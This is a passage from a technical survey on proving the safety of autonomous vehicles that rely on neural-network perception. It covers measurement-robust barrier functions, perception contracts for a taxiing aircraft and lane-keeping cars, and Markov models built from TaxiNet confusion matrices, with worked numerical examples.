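Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend this correction to systems in which the action enters linearly, so that ḣ = a(x) + b(x)u. Here a is the rate at which h changes without any action, and b is the effect of the action. The filter knows only the estimate x̂, so it requires

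a(x̂) + b(x̂)u − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|) ≥ −α h(x̂)

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the steepest slopes of a, αh and b. The subtracted term is the most by which using x̂ instead of x can make an action look safer than it is. For the wall, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ is 0.5, which gives the same reduction of 0.5 m/s. The term with |u| discourages strong actions if their effect depends on a state that the filter does not know exactly.

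Such an action may not exist. If the error is large enough that b could be zero or have the opposite sign, no action reliably helps, and the vehicle must be safe without one. Dean and colleagues derive how much error each state tolerates:

tolerance(x) = max { |b(x)| / (2L₃), (a(x) + αh(x)) / (2(L₁ + L₂)) }

The tolerance is large where actions are effective, or where the system would stay safe by itself with room to spare. This has a consequence for collecting data. Suppose the error at x is at most Lr + σ/√n, where n is the number of training states within a distance r, L describes how quickly the right answer varies, and σ how noisy the labels are. The filter then works if

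n > σ² / (tolerance(x) − Lr)²

With σ = 1 and Lr = 0.1, a state with a tolerance of 0.6 needs more than 4 training states nearby, and one with a tolerance of 0.2 needs more than 100. Training data should therefore be densest where the tolerance is smallest, often in states that a vehicle rarely visits. Corso and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for aircraft encounters, where they weighted training images by risk.

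The experiment simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled platform that has to balance. A regression method trained on 800 labelled images estimated its position and pitch from the images of a fixed external camera. From the same starting state, the Segway left the safe set with an ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the robust filter at ε = 0.2. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound, so the theorem did not strictly apply. The program also estimated the slopes on a grid. The result illustrates the method, but the run was not proved safe in advance.

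Later work measures what happens as the error grows. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) notes that a valid measurement-robust function may be impossible to find when the error is large. Some alternatives also check the condition at the estimate and subtract a margin. Others look for one action that is safe in every state the estimate allows, but these can get stuck in front of an obstacle. If a drone might be slightly to the left or right of a post, steering in either direction is wrong in some of the possible states.

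Rober and colleagues' compromise, the DMR-CBF, uses the worst case for a + αh but evaluates the effect of the action only at the estimate. After choosing an action, the program can check whether that action is safe in all possible states. A faster variant, the NMR-CBF, uses a neural network to supply the margin and loses the guarantee. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights past an obstacle at each of two error levels.

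| Safety filter | Collisions, level 0.1 | Collisions, level 0.3 | Failed to arrive in time, level 0.3 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Adaptive margin at the estimate | 0% | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| One action for all possible states | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

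Rober and colleagues also ran the learned variant on a four-legged robot whose odometry underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18%, with an extra sideways error of 15 cm. They supplied an error bound that grew during each trial to match the drift. The robot hit an obstacle in three of ten trials with a standard filter and in none with the learned one.

### One ε for all weather

All of these methods need a value for ε, and a useful one may not exist. A guarantee that covers every condition in the operational design domain must use the largest error in any of them. If an aircraft's estimate is accurate to 0.4 m in daylight but can be 9 m off on a wet night, the single bound is 9 m. In the worked example, the offset is then only guaranteed to settle within 9.2 m, which exceeds a taxiway limit of 8 m, so the proof fails even for daylight. Mitra and colleagues judge that uniform error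 bounds work in fairly stationary environments but become too restrictive as the environment varies more. The largest error is also hard to measure. Dean and colleagues point out in the 2019 study that the bootstrap, a standard method for judging an estimate by resampling the data, is generally unreliable for a maximum.

One can restrict the conditions until the bound is small enough, for instance by ruling out wet nights, but the vehicle then needs a way to recognise them. Another option is to let the bound vary with the state, as γ does in the worked example (see "Contracts between perception and control"). *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) assumes an error that is smaller near the training data, and *VISION-SLS* (2026) extends system level synthesis to nonlinear motion and lets the controller move to places where the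 images are more informative. Neither approach helps much with weather, which can increase the error at every position at once. A third option is to accept a bound that holds with high probability (see "Error bounds learned from calibration data").

The duration of an error matters too. The calculation with 9 m assumes an error of that size in the same direction at every step. Suppose instead that the error reaches 9 m only in occasional bad frames and is at most 0.4 m in the others. A vehicle that had settled within 0.6 m of the line is then at most 4.9 m off it after one bad frame, and within 2.75 m one step later. Two bad frames in a row can take it to 7.05 m, and three to 8.13 m. The vehicle therefore stays within its 8 m limit if no more than two bad frames occur in a row and it has time to recover in between, but fog can violate this condition because it lasts for more than two frames.

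*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) adapts ε to each image. A separate module scores how unfamiliar the image is, for instance by how much several independently trained networks disagree about it. The margin is the current score multiplied by the largest ratio of error to score found in calibration data. The method was tested on a simulated model car whose network had learned from laser scans of small round obstacles and now faced large squares, triangles and stars. In 1,000 runs, the car collided in 18% with a standard filter and in none with the adaptive filter, using either of two scoring methods.

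With one scoring method, the car reached its goal in 96% of runs, but the margin contained the true distance only 21% of the time, so a valid error bound was not what prevented the collisions. With the other method, the margin contained the true angle to the obstacle 99.99% of the time, but the car got stuck in 66% of runs. This is the same problem that a large ε causes, which the system was designed to avoid. In a fog-like test with a simulated four-legged robot, collisions fell from 97% to zero, but the robot had no goal to reach, so standing still counted as success. Yun and Azizan claim only empirical assurance, which depends on the module detecting unfamiliar images.

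### The smoothness assumption

The slope S and the constants in the barrier condition are valid only if nothing changes abruptly. In practice, the perception error can jump, for example when a centre line passes behind a parked vehicle or when a shadow looks like a line from one particular spot. If the network is badly wrong only in a strip 1 cm wide, a grid with points 10 cm apart will probably miss the strip, and the estimated slope will be far too low.

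The worked bound holds for any error of at most ε, even if the error jumps. Engineers need to assume that the error is smooth when they infer the error at new states from the error at recorded ones. In experiments that support this assumption, Dean and colleagues found that the error increased gradually with distance from the training data. The robust controller also behaved safely with the feature-matching method, whose error may jump when a match fails. Both observations come from a simulator with one fixed route.

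Smoothness matters again if the vehicle uses an observer, a program that predicts the next state from the equations of motion and corrects the prediction with each measurement. Engineers prefer contracting observers, in which any two estimates move closer together at every step, so the effect of a wrong initial estimate soon fades. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which a contracting controller and a contracting observer form a stable loop, even if the vehicle would be unstable without control.

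*Geometry–Induced Contraction Degradation and Stabilization of Learning-Enabled Observers* (Acharya and Fleck, 2026) shows that an accurate network can break this property, because a small output error does not limit the slope of the output. Suppose a network returns x + 0.1 sin(50x) for a stationary vehicle at offset x in metres. Its error never exceeds 10 cm, but its slope varies between −4 and 6. An observer compares this output with the output it would expect at its own estimate, and corrects the estimate by k times the difference. Where the slope is −4 and k is 0.5, an estimate that is 1 mm off becomes 3 mm off. No other k works everywhere, because a positive k enlarges small errors where the slope is −4 and a negative k does so where it is 6. With k = 0.5, the estimate still settles within 20 cm of the truth, because that bound depends only on the size of the network's error. Acharya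 and Fleck calculate when adjusting k can restore contraction and when the observer needs a different structure. They also report experiments with real images in which the measurements are accurate but the observer needs a different structure.

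## Contracts between perception and control

A perception contract specifies, for each true state, which estimates are good enough. Unlike a single error bound ε, it can allow larger errors in some states than in others. An aircraft in the middle of a taxiway, for example, can tolerate a much worse estimate than one about to roll off the edge. The contract also lets control engineers prove that the vehicle is safe as long as the estimates satisfy the contract, while the perception team separately checks that the network's estimates do.

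### Correctness and conformance

Computer scientists call this way of splitting a proof assume-guarantee reasoning. They write ⟨A⟩ X ⟨P⟩ if every system that contains the component X and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P. For a vehicle the rule is:

- from ⟨A⟩ controller and dynamics ⟨P⟩
- and ⟨true⟩ camera and network ⟨A⟩
- conclude ⟨true⟩ whole loop ⟨P⟩

where "true" stands for no assumption at all. The assumption A is the contract M(s, ŝ), a relation that holds if ŝ is an acceptable estimate in the true state s. Let C be a set of states that contains all starting states and no unsafe ones. The two premises then become two obligations:

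- Correctness: if s is in C and M(s, ŝ) holds, then f(s, c(ŝ)) is in C.
- Conformance: M(s, p(h(s, ξ))) holds for every s in C and every ξ in Ξ.

Conformance and correctness together make C invariant. In any state in C, conformance ensures that the estimate is acceptable, and correctness then ensures that the next state is also in C. The uniform error bound of the previous section is the special case in which M(s, ŝ) means |ŝ − s| ≤ ε.

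Correctness involves only the controller and the dynamics, so existing tools can prove it. Conformance involves the camera, so engineers instead run the network on images whose true state they know and count how often M(s, ŝ) holds. If a share q of n random images conforms, then with probability 1 − δ the true share is at least

q − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 300 images and 90% confidence, the subtracted term is 0.062. If all 300 images conform, a sharper calculation is possible, but it still allows up to 0.8% of estimates to violate the contract. At twenty images a second, that could mean one violation every six or seven seconds. A violation may not cause an accident, but the proof no longer covers the system's behavior after one occurs.

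### A contract for the taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe a model of the taxiing aircraft that is small enough to work through by hand. The offset is left, centre or right, with the boundaries 2.7 m from the line. The heading is left, straight or right, with the boundaries at about 11.7°. The controller chooses one of three commands from the estimated classes:

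- It turns right if the estimate is (left, heading straight), (left, heading left) or (centre, heading left).
- It turns left for the mirror images of these three.
- It goes straight for (centre, heading straight), (left, heading right) and (right, heading left).

A turn changes the heading by one class. If the aircraft is then heading left or right, it also moves one offset class in that direction. The aircraft fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns beyond the 35° heading limit.

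If the aircraft is on the left and heading left, another left turn would exceed the heading limit, and going straight would take it off the taxiway. Only a right turn is safe, so the contract permits only the three estimates that lead to one. If the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight, any command is safe, so the contract permits all nine estimates. The same reasoning gives the other rows.

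| True state | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates |
|---|---|---|
| centre, heading straight | all | 9 of 9 |
| centre, heading left | straight, right | 6 of 9 |
| centre, heading right | straight, left | 6 of 9 |
| left, heading straight | straight, right | 6 of 9 |
| right, heading straight | straight, left | 6 of 9 |
| left, heading left | right | 3 of 9 |
| right, heading right | left | 3 of 9 |

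An aircraft that starts in the centre, heading straight, cannot reach the two missing combinations. Every state in the table has at least one safe command, and every safe command leads to another state in the table, so the seven states form an invariant set, which proves correctness. The contract permits 39 of the 63 pairs of true state and estimate, and the estimate is exactly right in only seven of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues' program derives such rules automatically, and their industrial partner uses the rules to help write requirements for the network.

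The proof applies to the model with three classes, which is cruder than the aircraft. An aircraft 7.9 m to the left and pointing 11° to the left counts as "left, heading straight". In the model, it stays in that class if it goes straight. At 5 m/s, a real aircraft would move almost a metre further left within a second and leave the taxiway. A proof about the aircraft would need a model that includes this possibility.

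### Why the network cannot check its own contract

A program's specification usually relates its inputs to its outputs. A perception contract instead relates the network's output ŝ to the true state s, which is not an input because the network receives only the image. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) compares s to a ghost variable, which appears in a program's specification but not in the running program. A network verifier cannot check the contract by itself because it would need to know which images belong to which state.

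There may also be no network that can satisfy a correct contract. If fog is so dense that every image is the same grey, a network has to return the same estimate in every state. In the table, (left, heading left) and (right, heading right) have no acceptable estimate in common, so any network violates the contract in at least one of them. The only remedies are another sensor or a rule against taxiing in such fog.

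### Fitting a contract to a network

The hand-built contract follows from the controller and the dynamics alone, so nothing ensures that a particular network conforms to it. Another approach is to examine the network's typical errors first and design the contract around them.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, did this for a simulated electric vehicle that stays in its lane using LaneNet, a network that detects lane markings. They divide offsets of up to 1.2 m and heading errors of up to 15° into 40, 80 or 160 cells. In each cell, linear regression on labelled images predicts the network's usual estimate, which may be biased. An optimiser then computes the distance from this prediction to the nearest estimate that would make the controller act unsafely. The contract permits every estimate closer than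 that. It is correct by construction, and no other safe ball around the prediction includes more of the network's estimates.

Hsieh and colleagues measured agreement on at least 300 images per cell. With 160 cells, agreement exceeded 90% in several. It was higher with smaller cells and when all test images came from a two-lane road instead of a mix of two-, four- and six-lane roads. Their other experiment, with a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, showed much the same pattern.

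Agreement was lowest in the middle of the lane, where the vehicle was safest. The invariant required that a combined measure of offset and heading error never increase. If the vehicle is 1 cm left of the centre and the network places it 1 cm to the right, the controller steers left and the measure increases, which is harmless but violates the contract. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the measure stay below a fixed limit, the low agreement in the middle disappeared. Agreement remained low in the corners of the grid, where the vehicle is in real danger because it is far to one side and pointing further out. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading these percentages as the probability of a safe trip, because the test images are spread evenly over each cell, unlike the states a real vehicle visits.

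A ball is a poor shape for a contract if only errors in one direction are dangerous. Astorga and colleagues therefore express contracts as decision trees. A learning program generates a tree that permits all the harmless pairs of true state and estimate that occurred on training images. A solver then searches for a pair that the tree permits but that would violate the invariant. If it finds one, the learning program adds it as a negative example and generates another tree. This repeats until the solver finds no more violations.

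One of the resulting contracts covers a car 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left of the centre line and pointing slightly towards it. If the errors in offset (in metres) and heading (in radians) add up to less than 0.163, the contract only requires the heading error to be below 0.132 radians (7.6°). Both limits apply only to errors that make the car steer away from the centre line. Errors in the other direction can be any size, since they only make the car steer harder towards the centre.

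Astorga and colleagues compared the two kinds of contract on the same vehicle, with the invariant relaxed near the middle of the lane. The trees in the table use only the errors in offset and heading. A region counts as safe if no training image in it led to a violation. Agreement is the share of test estimates that the contract correctly classifies as harmless or harmful.

| | Balls | Decision trees |
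|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Time per region | 5.3 s | 94 s |
| Agreement in safe regions, average | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| Agreement in safe regions, worst | 71.4% | 99.0% |
| Agreement in other regions, average | 56.8% | 96.4% |
| Agreement in other regions, worst | 0% | 72.3% |

On images from 800 simulated drives, the trees again agreed with the data 99.9% of the time in safe regions and 80–89% of the time in other regions. With the strict invariant, agreement fell to 90–92% in safe regions and, for one type of tree, to 54% in other regions.

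High agreement in the unsafe regions means that the contract correctly rejects many of the network's estimates there, so the network does not conform. Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that the lane-keeping car is not safe with its current network, which often fails when the car is near the edge of the road and the camera points away from it. The solver approximates trigonometric functions, so it sometimes returns counterexamples that the contract already excludes. If it returns only these false counterexamples, the tool accepts the contract as correct, which Astorga and colleagues concede is not strictly a proof.

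Checking an estimate against a contract reveals more than watching whether the car stays in its lane. In one test image, LaneNet mistook a three-lane road for a two-lane road, and the car kept its heading instead of steering to the right. This did not violate the invariant at low speed, but it would have at higher speeds. The contract has to hold at every speed in the model, so the estimate violates it even when the car is driving slowly.

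Another option is to change the controller and leave the network as it is. Astorga and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Ghosh and colleagues that simulates the closed loop to find failures, learns a simple model of perception, and synthesises a controller. The method focuses on finding failures, so it complements a proof of correctness but doesn't replace it.

### Finding conditions in which the aircraft can land

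A contract that has to cover all weather, such as one with a single ε, may be impossible to satisfy. But if both obligations hold for a smaller set of conditions, that set is a candidate for the operational design domain.

In the previous section's example, an error of up to 9 m on wet nights made the proof fail even for daylight. Suppose the largest error in all other conditions is 3 m, at dusk. The vehicle then settles within 3.2 m of its line, well inside its limit of 8 m. The engineers have proved nothing about wet nights, but they now know to exclude them.

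*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) automates this search. Its main example is an aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft follows a 3° slope from 2,300 m away and has to stay within a region that narrows towards the touchdown point. Neural networks and conventional vision software estimate its position and orientation relative to the runway, and the quality of the estimate depends on the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

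For a given set of conditions, the program samples states and lighting and fits a contract made of two functions of the true state. These predict the typical estimate and the radius around it that contains a chosen share of the estimates. If the aircraft is safe for every estimate the contract permits, the search ends. Otherwise, the program refines the sets of states and conditions and fits a new contract. Li and colleagues show that the search ends with either a proof or a condition in which the aircraft violates the requirement, provided that the contract converges to the network's actual output as the set of conditions narrows to a single one.

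The search found lighting conditions in which the contract guarantees a safe landing and others, such as a low sun, in which the landing may be unsafe. The set of safe conditions is not convex, so separate limits on brightness and the sun's angle would either include unsafe combinations or exclude safe ones. The method also worked for a racing drone with 12 state variables that flies through a series of gates.

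The proof covers only correctness. The radius deliberately excludes a small share of estimates. The program also fits the contract to the same samples it uses to calculate conformance. The formula with the square root assumes a contract chosen before sampling, so a strict guarantee would require a fresh set of samples. The search also varies only the conditions that engineers have listed.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that the taxiing network TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. With a separate contract for each condition, errors in the dark would not count against the network's performance in daylight, but the aircraft would have to know which contract applies.

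### Contracts that mention only estimates

Engineers can check a contract in a simulator or on a test track with extra position sensors, where they know the true state. During an ordinary trip the true state is unknown, which is why the vehicle needs the network, so the contract as written cannot serve as a runtime monitor.

Păsăreanu and colleagues use assumptions about the estimates alone. They compute the weakest such assumption, which excludes only the sequences of estimates that could lead to a failure.

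1. Combine controller and dynamics into one model, let the estimate take any value at every step, and mark the failures.
2. Work backwards and also mark every state from which the model can reach a failure before perception gets another chance to prevent it.
3. Hide the true states. Group together all states of the model that the same sequence of estimates could have led to, and mark the whole group if it contains a marked state.
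4. Delete everything marked. The remaining sequences of estimates are safe.

The third step makes the assumption stricter. If the system could be in any of several states given the estimates so far, the assumption must exclude every next estimate that would be dangerous in any of those states. For some systems, this may exclude every sequence of estimates.

For the aircraft with three offset classes, the resulting monitor has seven states. With 101 offset classes it has 301, and the computation took 82 seconds. The 101 offset classes and three heading classes give 303 combinations, two of which the aircraft cannot reach, so the monitor has exactly one state for each position and heading the aircraft can be in. The monitor starts from the aircraft's known initial state, in the centre and heading straight, and computes every later state from the commands. If the first estimate makes the controller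 turn right, the aircraft must now be on the right and heading right, and the monitor accepts only estimates that lead to a left turn.

In effect, the monitor tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning. This works in a model where each command has exactly one outcome, but a gust of wind or a slippery patch would put a real aircraft somewhere else, and the monitor would not detect the difference. If this calculation were reliable, the aircraft would not need a camera. If the model allowed for wind, several true states would fit the same estimates, and the assumption would become stricter.

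The monitor can also interrupt the trip often. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the probability that each of two versions of TaxiNet violates the assumption at some point during a trip (see "Markov models built from measured error rates"). For both, this probability approaches 1 as the trip gets longer, but it rises much more slowly for the more accurate network.

### Correcting estimates while driving

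Another reply is to read the contract backwards. If the network returns ŝ, the true state must be one of those in which ŝ was possible:

M⁻¹(ŝ) = { s : M(s, ŝ) }

Suppose the network's distance estimate is never off by more than 5 m. If the estimate is 20 m, the obstacle is between 15 and 25 m away, and a cautious controller brakes as if it were 15 m away. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies this idea in a module between the network and an existing controller. The module computes the set of possible states, picks the riskiest one and passes it to the controller in place of the network's estimate.

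The vehicle provably stays safe if the controller is safe with perfect perception, the set always contains the true state, and any command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. The proof does not assume that the contract is correct. If the contract were also correct, the vehicle would be safe without the module. Correction is useful for networks whose errors are well described but too large for the controller to tolerate.

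The condition on risk suits distances, because a car that brakes hard enough for an obstacle at 15 m also stops for one at 25 m. It is much harder to satisfy for steering. The safe command near the left edge of a lane is to steer right, but the same command near the right edge takes the car out of the lane, even if the car is slightly further from that edge. Miao and colleagues measure risk by how close the car is to each limit and chose the weights by trial and error, but they do not prove that the resulting measure satisfies the condition.

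A Bayesian neural network generates the set of possible states. Its parameters are random, so repeated runs on the same estimate return different possible true states. Miao and colleagues trained it on 5,000 pairs of estimate and true state from three hours of driving in the CARLA simulator. The test vehicle had to keep to its lane and stay at a safe distance from the car in front. The researchers combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios.

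With perfect perception, the vehicle completed all 54 scenarios safely. With the uncorrected networks, it completed only the nine in clear weather and failed in all 45 with rain and fog. The module prevented 33 of these failures (73%) and caused none in clear weather. In those 33 scenarios, the vehicle took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so it did not achieve safety by simply stopping.

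Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state was missing from the computed set. On test data from new scenarios, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, whereas the theorem requires 100%. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering controller and none with another, although both relied on the same networks and module. The harm from a missing state therefore seems to depend on the controller as well.

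A larger set would contain the true state more often but would make the vehicle more cautious. In one foggy scene, the detector missed the car in front. If that can happen at any distance, "no car ahead" could be reported when a car is directly in front, and a module designed to allow for this would brake even when the road was empty.

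## Markov models built from measured error rates

A perception contract proves a vehicle safe only if the network satisfies it in every frame, and none of the networks in the previous section did. Engineers can still estimate how likely the vehicle is to fail by using a Markov model, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. They get the model's probabilities by counting the network's errors on labelled images. Unlike the loops with an image generator, the model contains no images, so its size doesn't depend on the number of pixels or network parameters.

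### From a confusion matrix to transition probabilities

In their closed-loop study of TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues used 11,108 labelled taxiway images from their industrial partner. The network assigned 62.4% of the images to the correct offset class, out of five (far left, near left, centre, near right, far right), and 70.0% to the correct heading class, out of three.

A confusion matrix C breaks these averages down. Its entry C(s, ŝ) is the number of test images with true class s and estimated class ŝ. Dividing each entry by the total of its row gives the probability of each estimate in that state:

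α(s, ŝ) = C(s, ŝ) / (number of images with true class s)

The table gives these probabilities for TaxiNet. It merges near and far estimates, because the controller treats them alike.

| True class | Images | Estimated left | Estimated centre or straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset far left | 398 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0 |
| Offset near left | 2,693 | 0.372 | 0.627 | 0.001 |
| Offset centre | 4,084 | 0.010 | 0.842 | 0.148 |
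| Offset near right | 3,304 | 0.001 | 0.339 | 0.660 |
| Offset far right | 629 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.760 |
| Heading left | 2,101 | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Heading straight | 7,035 | 0.304 | 0.675 | 0.021 |
| Heading right | 1,972 | 0.107 | 0.377 | 0.516 |

By Păsăreanu and colleagues' own counts, the network confuses left and right of the centre line in eight images, four in each direction, although they write that it makes no blatant errors of this kind. It confuses left and right headings much more often, and outputs a heading to the left for 211 of the 1,972 images with a heading to the right.

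The controller and the equations of motion determine what each estimate leads to. The probability of moving from s to s′ is therefore the total probability of all estimates that make the controller steer the aircraft there:

P(s, s′) = sum of α(s, ŝ) over all ŝ with f(s, c(ŝ)) = s′

### Two decisions worked by hand

By the rules from the previous section, the controller turns right on the estimates (left, straight), (left, left) and (centre, left), and left on their mirror images. Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight, so that any turn is a mistake. Treating the errors in offset and heading as independent, as the published model does, gives

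P(turn right) = 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.304 + 0.675) = 0.266

P(turn left) = 0.842 × 0.021 + 0.148 × (0.675 + 0.021) = 0.121

The aircraft goes straight with the remaining probability of 0.614. Of this, 0.045 comes from cases where both estimates are wrong but the errors cancel, because the network places the aircraft on the right and heading left.

After a wrong right turn, the aircraft is near right and heading right. A second right turn would exceed the heading limit of 35°. Its probability is

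0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.107 + 0.377) = 0.0368

After a wrong left turn, a second left turn has a probability of only 0.001 × 0.043 = 0.00004. The probability of exceeding the heading limit within two decisions is therefore

0.266 × 0.0368 + 0.121 × 0.00004 = 0.0098

or 0.98%. Almost all of it comes from the right, because the network recognises 96% of headings to the left but only 52% of headings to the right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the position of the camera is responsible. The overall accuracy of 70.0% gives no hint of this asymmetry.

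Leaving the taxiway takes at least three decisions: a wrong turn, and then going straight twice when the aircraft should turn back. On the right, the second and third of these have the probabilities

0.339 × 0.377 + 0.660 × 0.107 + 0.001 × 0.516 = 0.199

0.240 × 0.377 + 0.760 × 0.107 = 0.172

so this route has a probability of 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091. The route on the left adds less than 0.0001, which makes the chance of leaving the taxiway within three decisions 0.91%.

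### What the model checker adds

For longer trips, the number of routes soon becomes too large to list. A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, avoids listing them. Let xₙ(s) be the probability of failing within n steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already a failure and 0 if s is safe and no steps remain. For every other case, the program computes

xₙ(s) = sum over all s′ of P(s, s′) xₙ₋₁(s′)

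Each additional step requires one pass over the transitions, however many routes there are. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30 steps.

The engineer states the question in a probabilistic temporal logic, here as P=? [F off], where F is another notation for "eventually" and "off" means that the aircraft has left the taxiway. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to construct a Markov chain from a confusion matrix so that the chain and the system satisfy a temporal formula with the same probability. The method therefore also covers requirements about order, such as stopping before a crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting.

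In the TaxiNet model, every safe state can eventually lead to a failure, so the failure probability approaches 1 as the trip gets longer. This doesn't mean that the real aircraft would eventually leave the taxiway, because the model moves the aircraft by whole classes, and an estimate that is a few centimetres off can count as an error if it crosses a class boundary. The probabilities are better suited to comparing two networks, or one network with and without an extra check.

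### A guard that rejects doubtful images

The study's extra check is a guard that examines the network's internal values for each image and rejects the image if they match a known pattern of failure. A program had learned these patterns by fitting decision trees to 5,554 other test images. One pattern, a list of eight limits on individual neurons, matched 755 of those images, and the network was off by more than 1 m or 5° on all of them. A robustness proof for each new image could also serve as a guard if it were fast enough, but Păsăreanu and colleagues could not use existing tools for this on TaxiNet.

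Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the guard. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts and hands the aircraft over to a fail-safe mode. The table compares the two versions. The last two rows repeat the sums above with the published probabilities for images that pass.

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Offset class correct | 62.4% | 65.8% |
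| Heading class correct | 70.0% | 76% |
| Mean error in offset | 1.19 m | 1.07 m |
| Mean error in heading | 7.9° | 6.4° |
| Heading right, read as left | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| Heading limit exceeded within two decisions | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| Taxiway left within three decisions | 0.91% | 0.40% |

Accuracy rises by only a few percentage points, but the chance of failure falls by more than half. The guard happens to remove many of the images in which the network makes its most damaging error, mistaking a heading to the right for one to the left.

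The model assumes that each attempt passes with probability 82.1%, independently of the last. The published code allows ten attempts, so the chance of aborting at any one decision would be 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But the next image shows the same taxiway a moment later in the same light, so if a shadow or a dirty lens made the first image fail, the second will probably fail too. The pass rate also depends on the state, and is 95% for headings to the left and 79% for straight ones.

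### How certain the probabilities are

Each α is estimated from a finite number of images. To account for this, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT. It treats every transition probability as an unknown parameter, writes the failure probability as a formula in these parameters, and uses the image counts to compute a confidence interval for the failure probability. The formula grows quickly with the length of the trip, and within a two-hour limit FACT could not go beyond a horizon of four steps, which is three steering decisions in the published code. PRISM can handle 30 steps, but its result has no confidence interval.

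Even four steps were feasible only without the transitions that never occurred in the data. An error that never appears in 398 independent images could still have a true rate of up to 0.75% at 95% confidence. The tool could complete only one comparison with and without these transitions, over three steps. Keeping them hardly changed the interval but increased the running time from 6 seconds to 141.

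More images would narrow these intervals but would not correct the assumption that offset and heading errors are independent. In the sum for a second right turn, the main term is the probability that the network reads "near right" as "centre" and "heading right" as "heading left" in the same image. The model multiplies the two error rates, 0.339 and 0.107, to get 0.036. If a shadow causes both errors, they tend to occur together, and the true value can be as high as 0.107. If they never coincide, it is zero. The published matrices are compatible with both values, so the 0.98% could be almost 3% or close to zero. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a confusion matrix for pairs of offset and heading would be more precise, but it would have 15 rows, some based on few images.

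### Error rates that depend on distance

A single confusion matrix can also average over states that the controller needs to tell apart. Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* therefore computes a separate matrix for every 10 m of distance. It uses 6,019 lidar scans from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and the PointPillars detection network. The chapter's counts give the following shares of missed objects.

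| Distance | Obstacles missed | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 10% | 34% |
| 11–20 m | 13% | 33% |
| 21–30 m | 22% | 35% |
| 31–40 m | 28% | 33% |
| 41–50 m | 38% | no pedestrians in the data |

A single matrix would put the miss rate for obstacles at 23% at every distance. That is too low at 45 m, where early detection would still let the car brake gently, and too high at 5 m. The miss rate for pedestrians hardly changes with distance.

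The chapter also changes what counts as an error. Suppose three pedestrians are waiting at a crosswalk and the detector misses each of them a third of the time, independently. It detects all three with probability 0.30 but at least one with probability 0.96, and the car has to stop whether there is one pedestrian or three. The revised matrix therefore records whether the detector found any pedestrians, not how many. Because a lidar covers all directions, a pedestrian detected behind the car could be counted in place of one missed at the same distance in front. To prevent this, the chapter divides each ring around the car into patches about 2.5 m wide, roughly the width of a car.

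The requirement also determines which errors matter. The example car must stop before the crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop otherwise. Tuning the detector to miss as few pedestrians as possible makes the car stop more often for other objects, which can violate the second part of the requirement. The chapter assumes that nothing in the scene moves and that the detector locates objects perfectly.

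### Intervals in place of single probabilities

The measured error rate in a distance band may differ from the true rate by chance, and the true rate may change within the band. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, account for both problems by giving each transition an interval of probabilities, which makes the model an interval Markov decision process. The model checker then computes the lowest and highest chance of a safe trip over all probabilities within the intervals and all next states that the bins allow.

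The system is an emergency brake with a detector that reports in each frame whether there is an obstacle. The car brakes only while the detector reports one. Building the model takes three steps.

1. Divide the distances into bins.
2. Compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. If the final result should hold with confidence 1 − α and there are m bins, each interval gets the confidence 1 − α/m. By the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances, all m intervals are then correct together with a probability of at least 1 − α.
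3. Fit a smooth curve, a logistic regression, to the detection rate over all distances. Widen each interval on both sides by the amount the curve changes within the bin.

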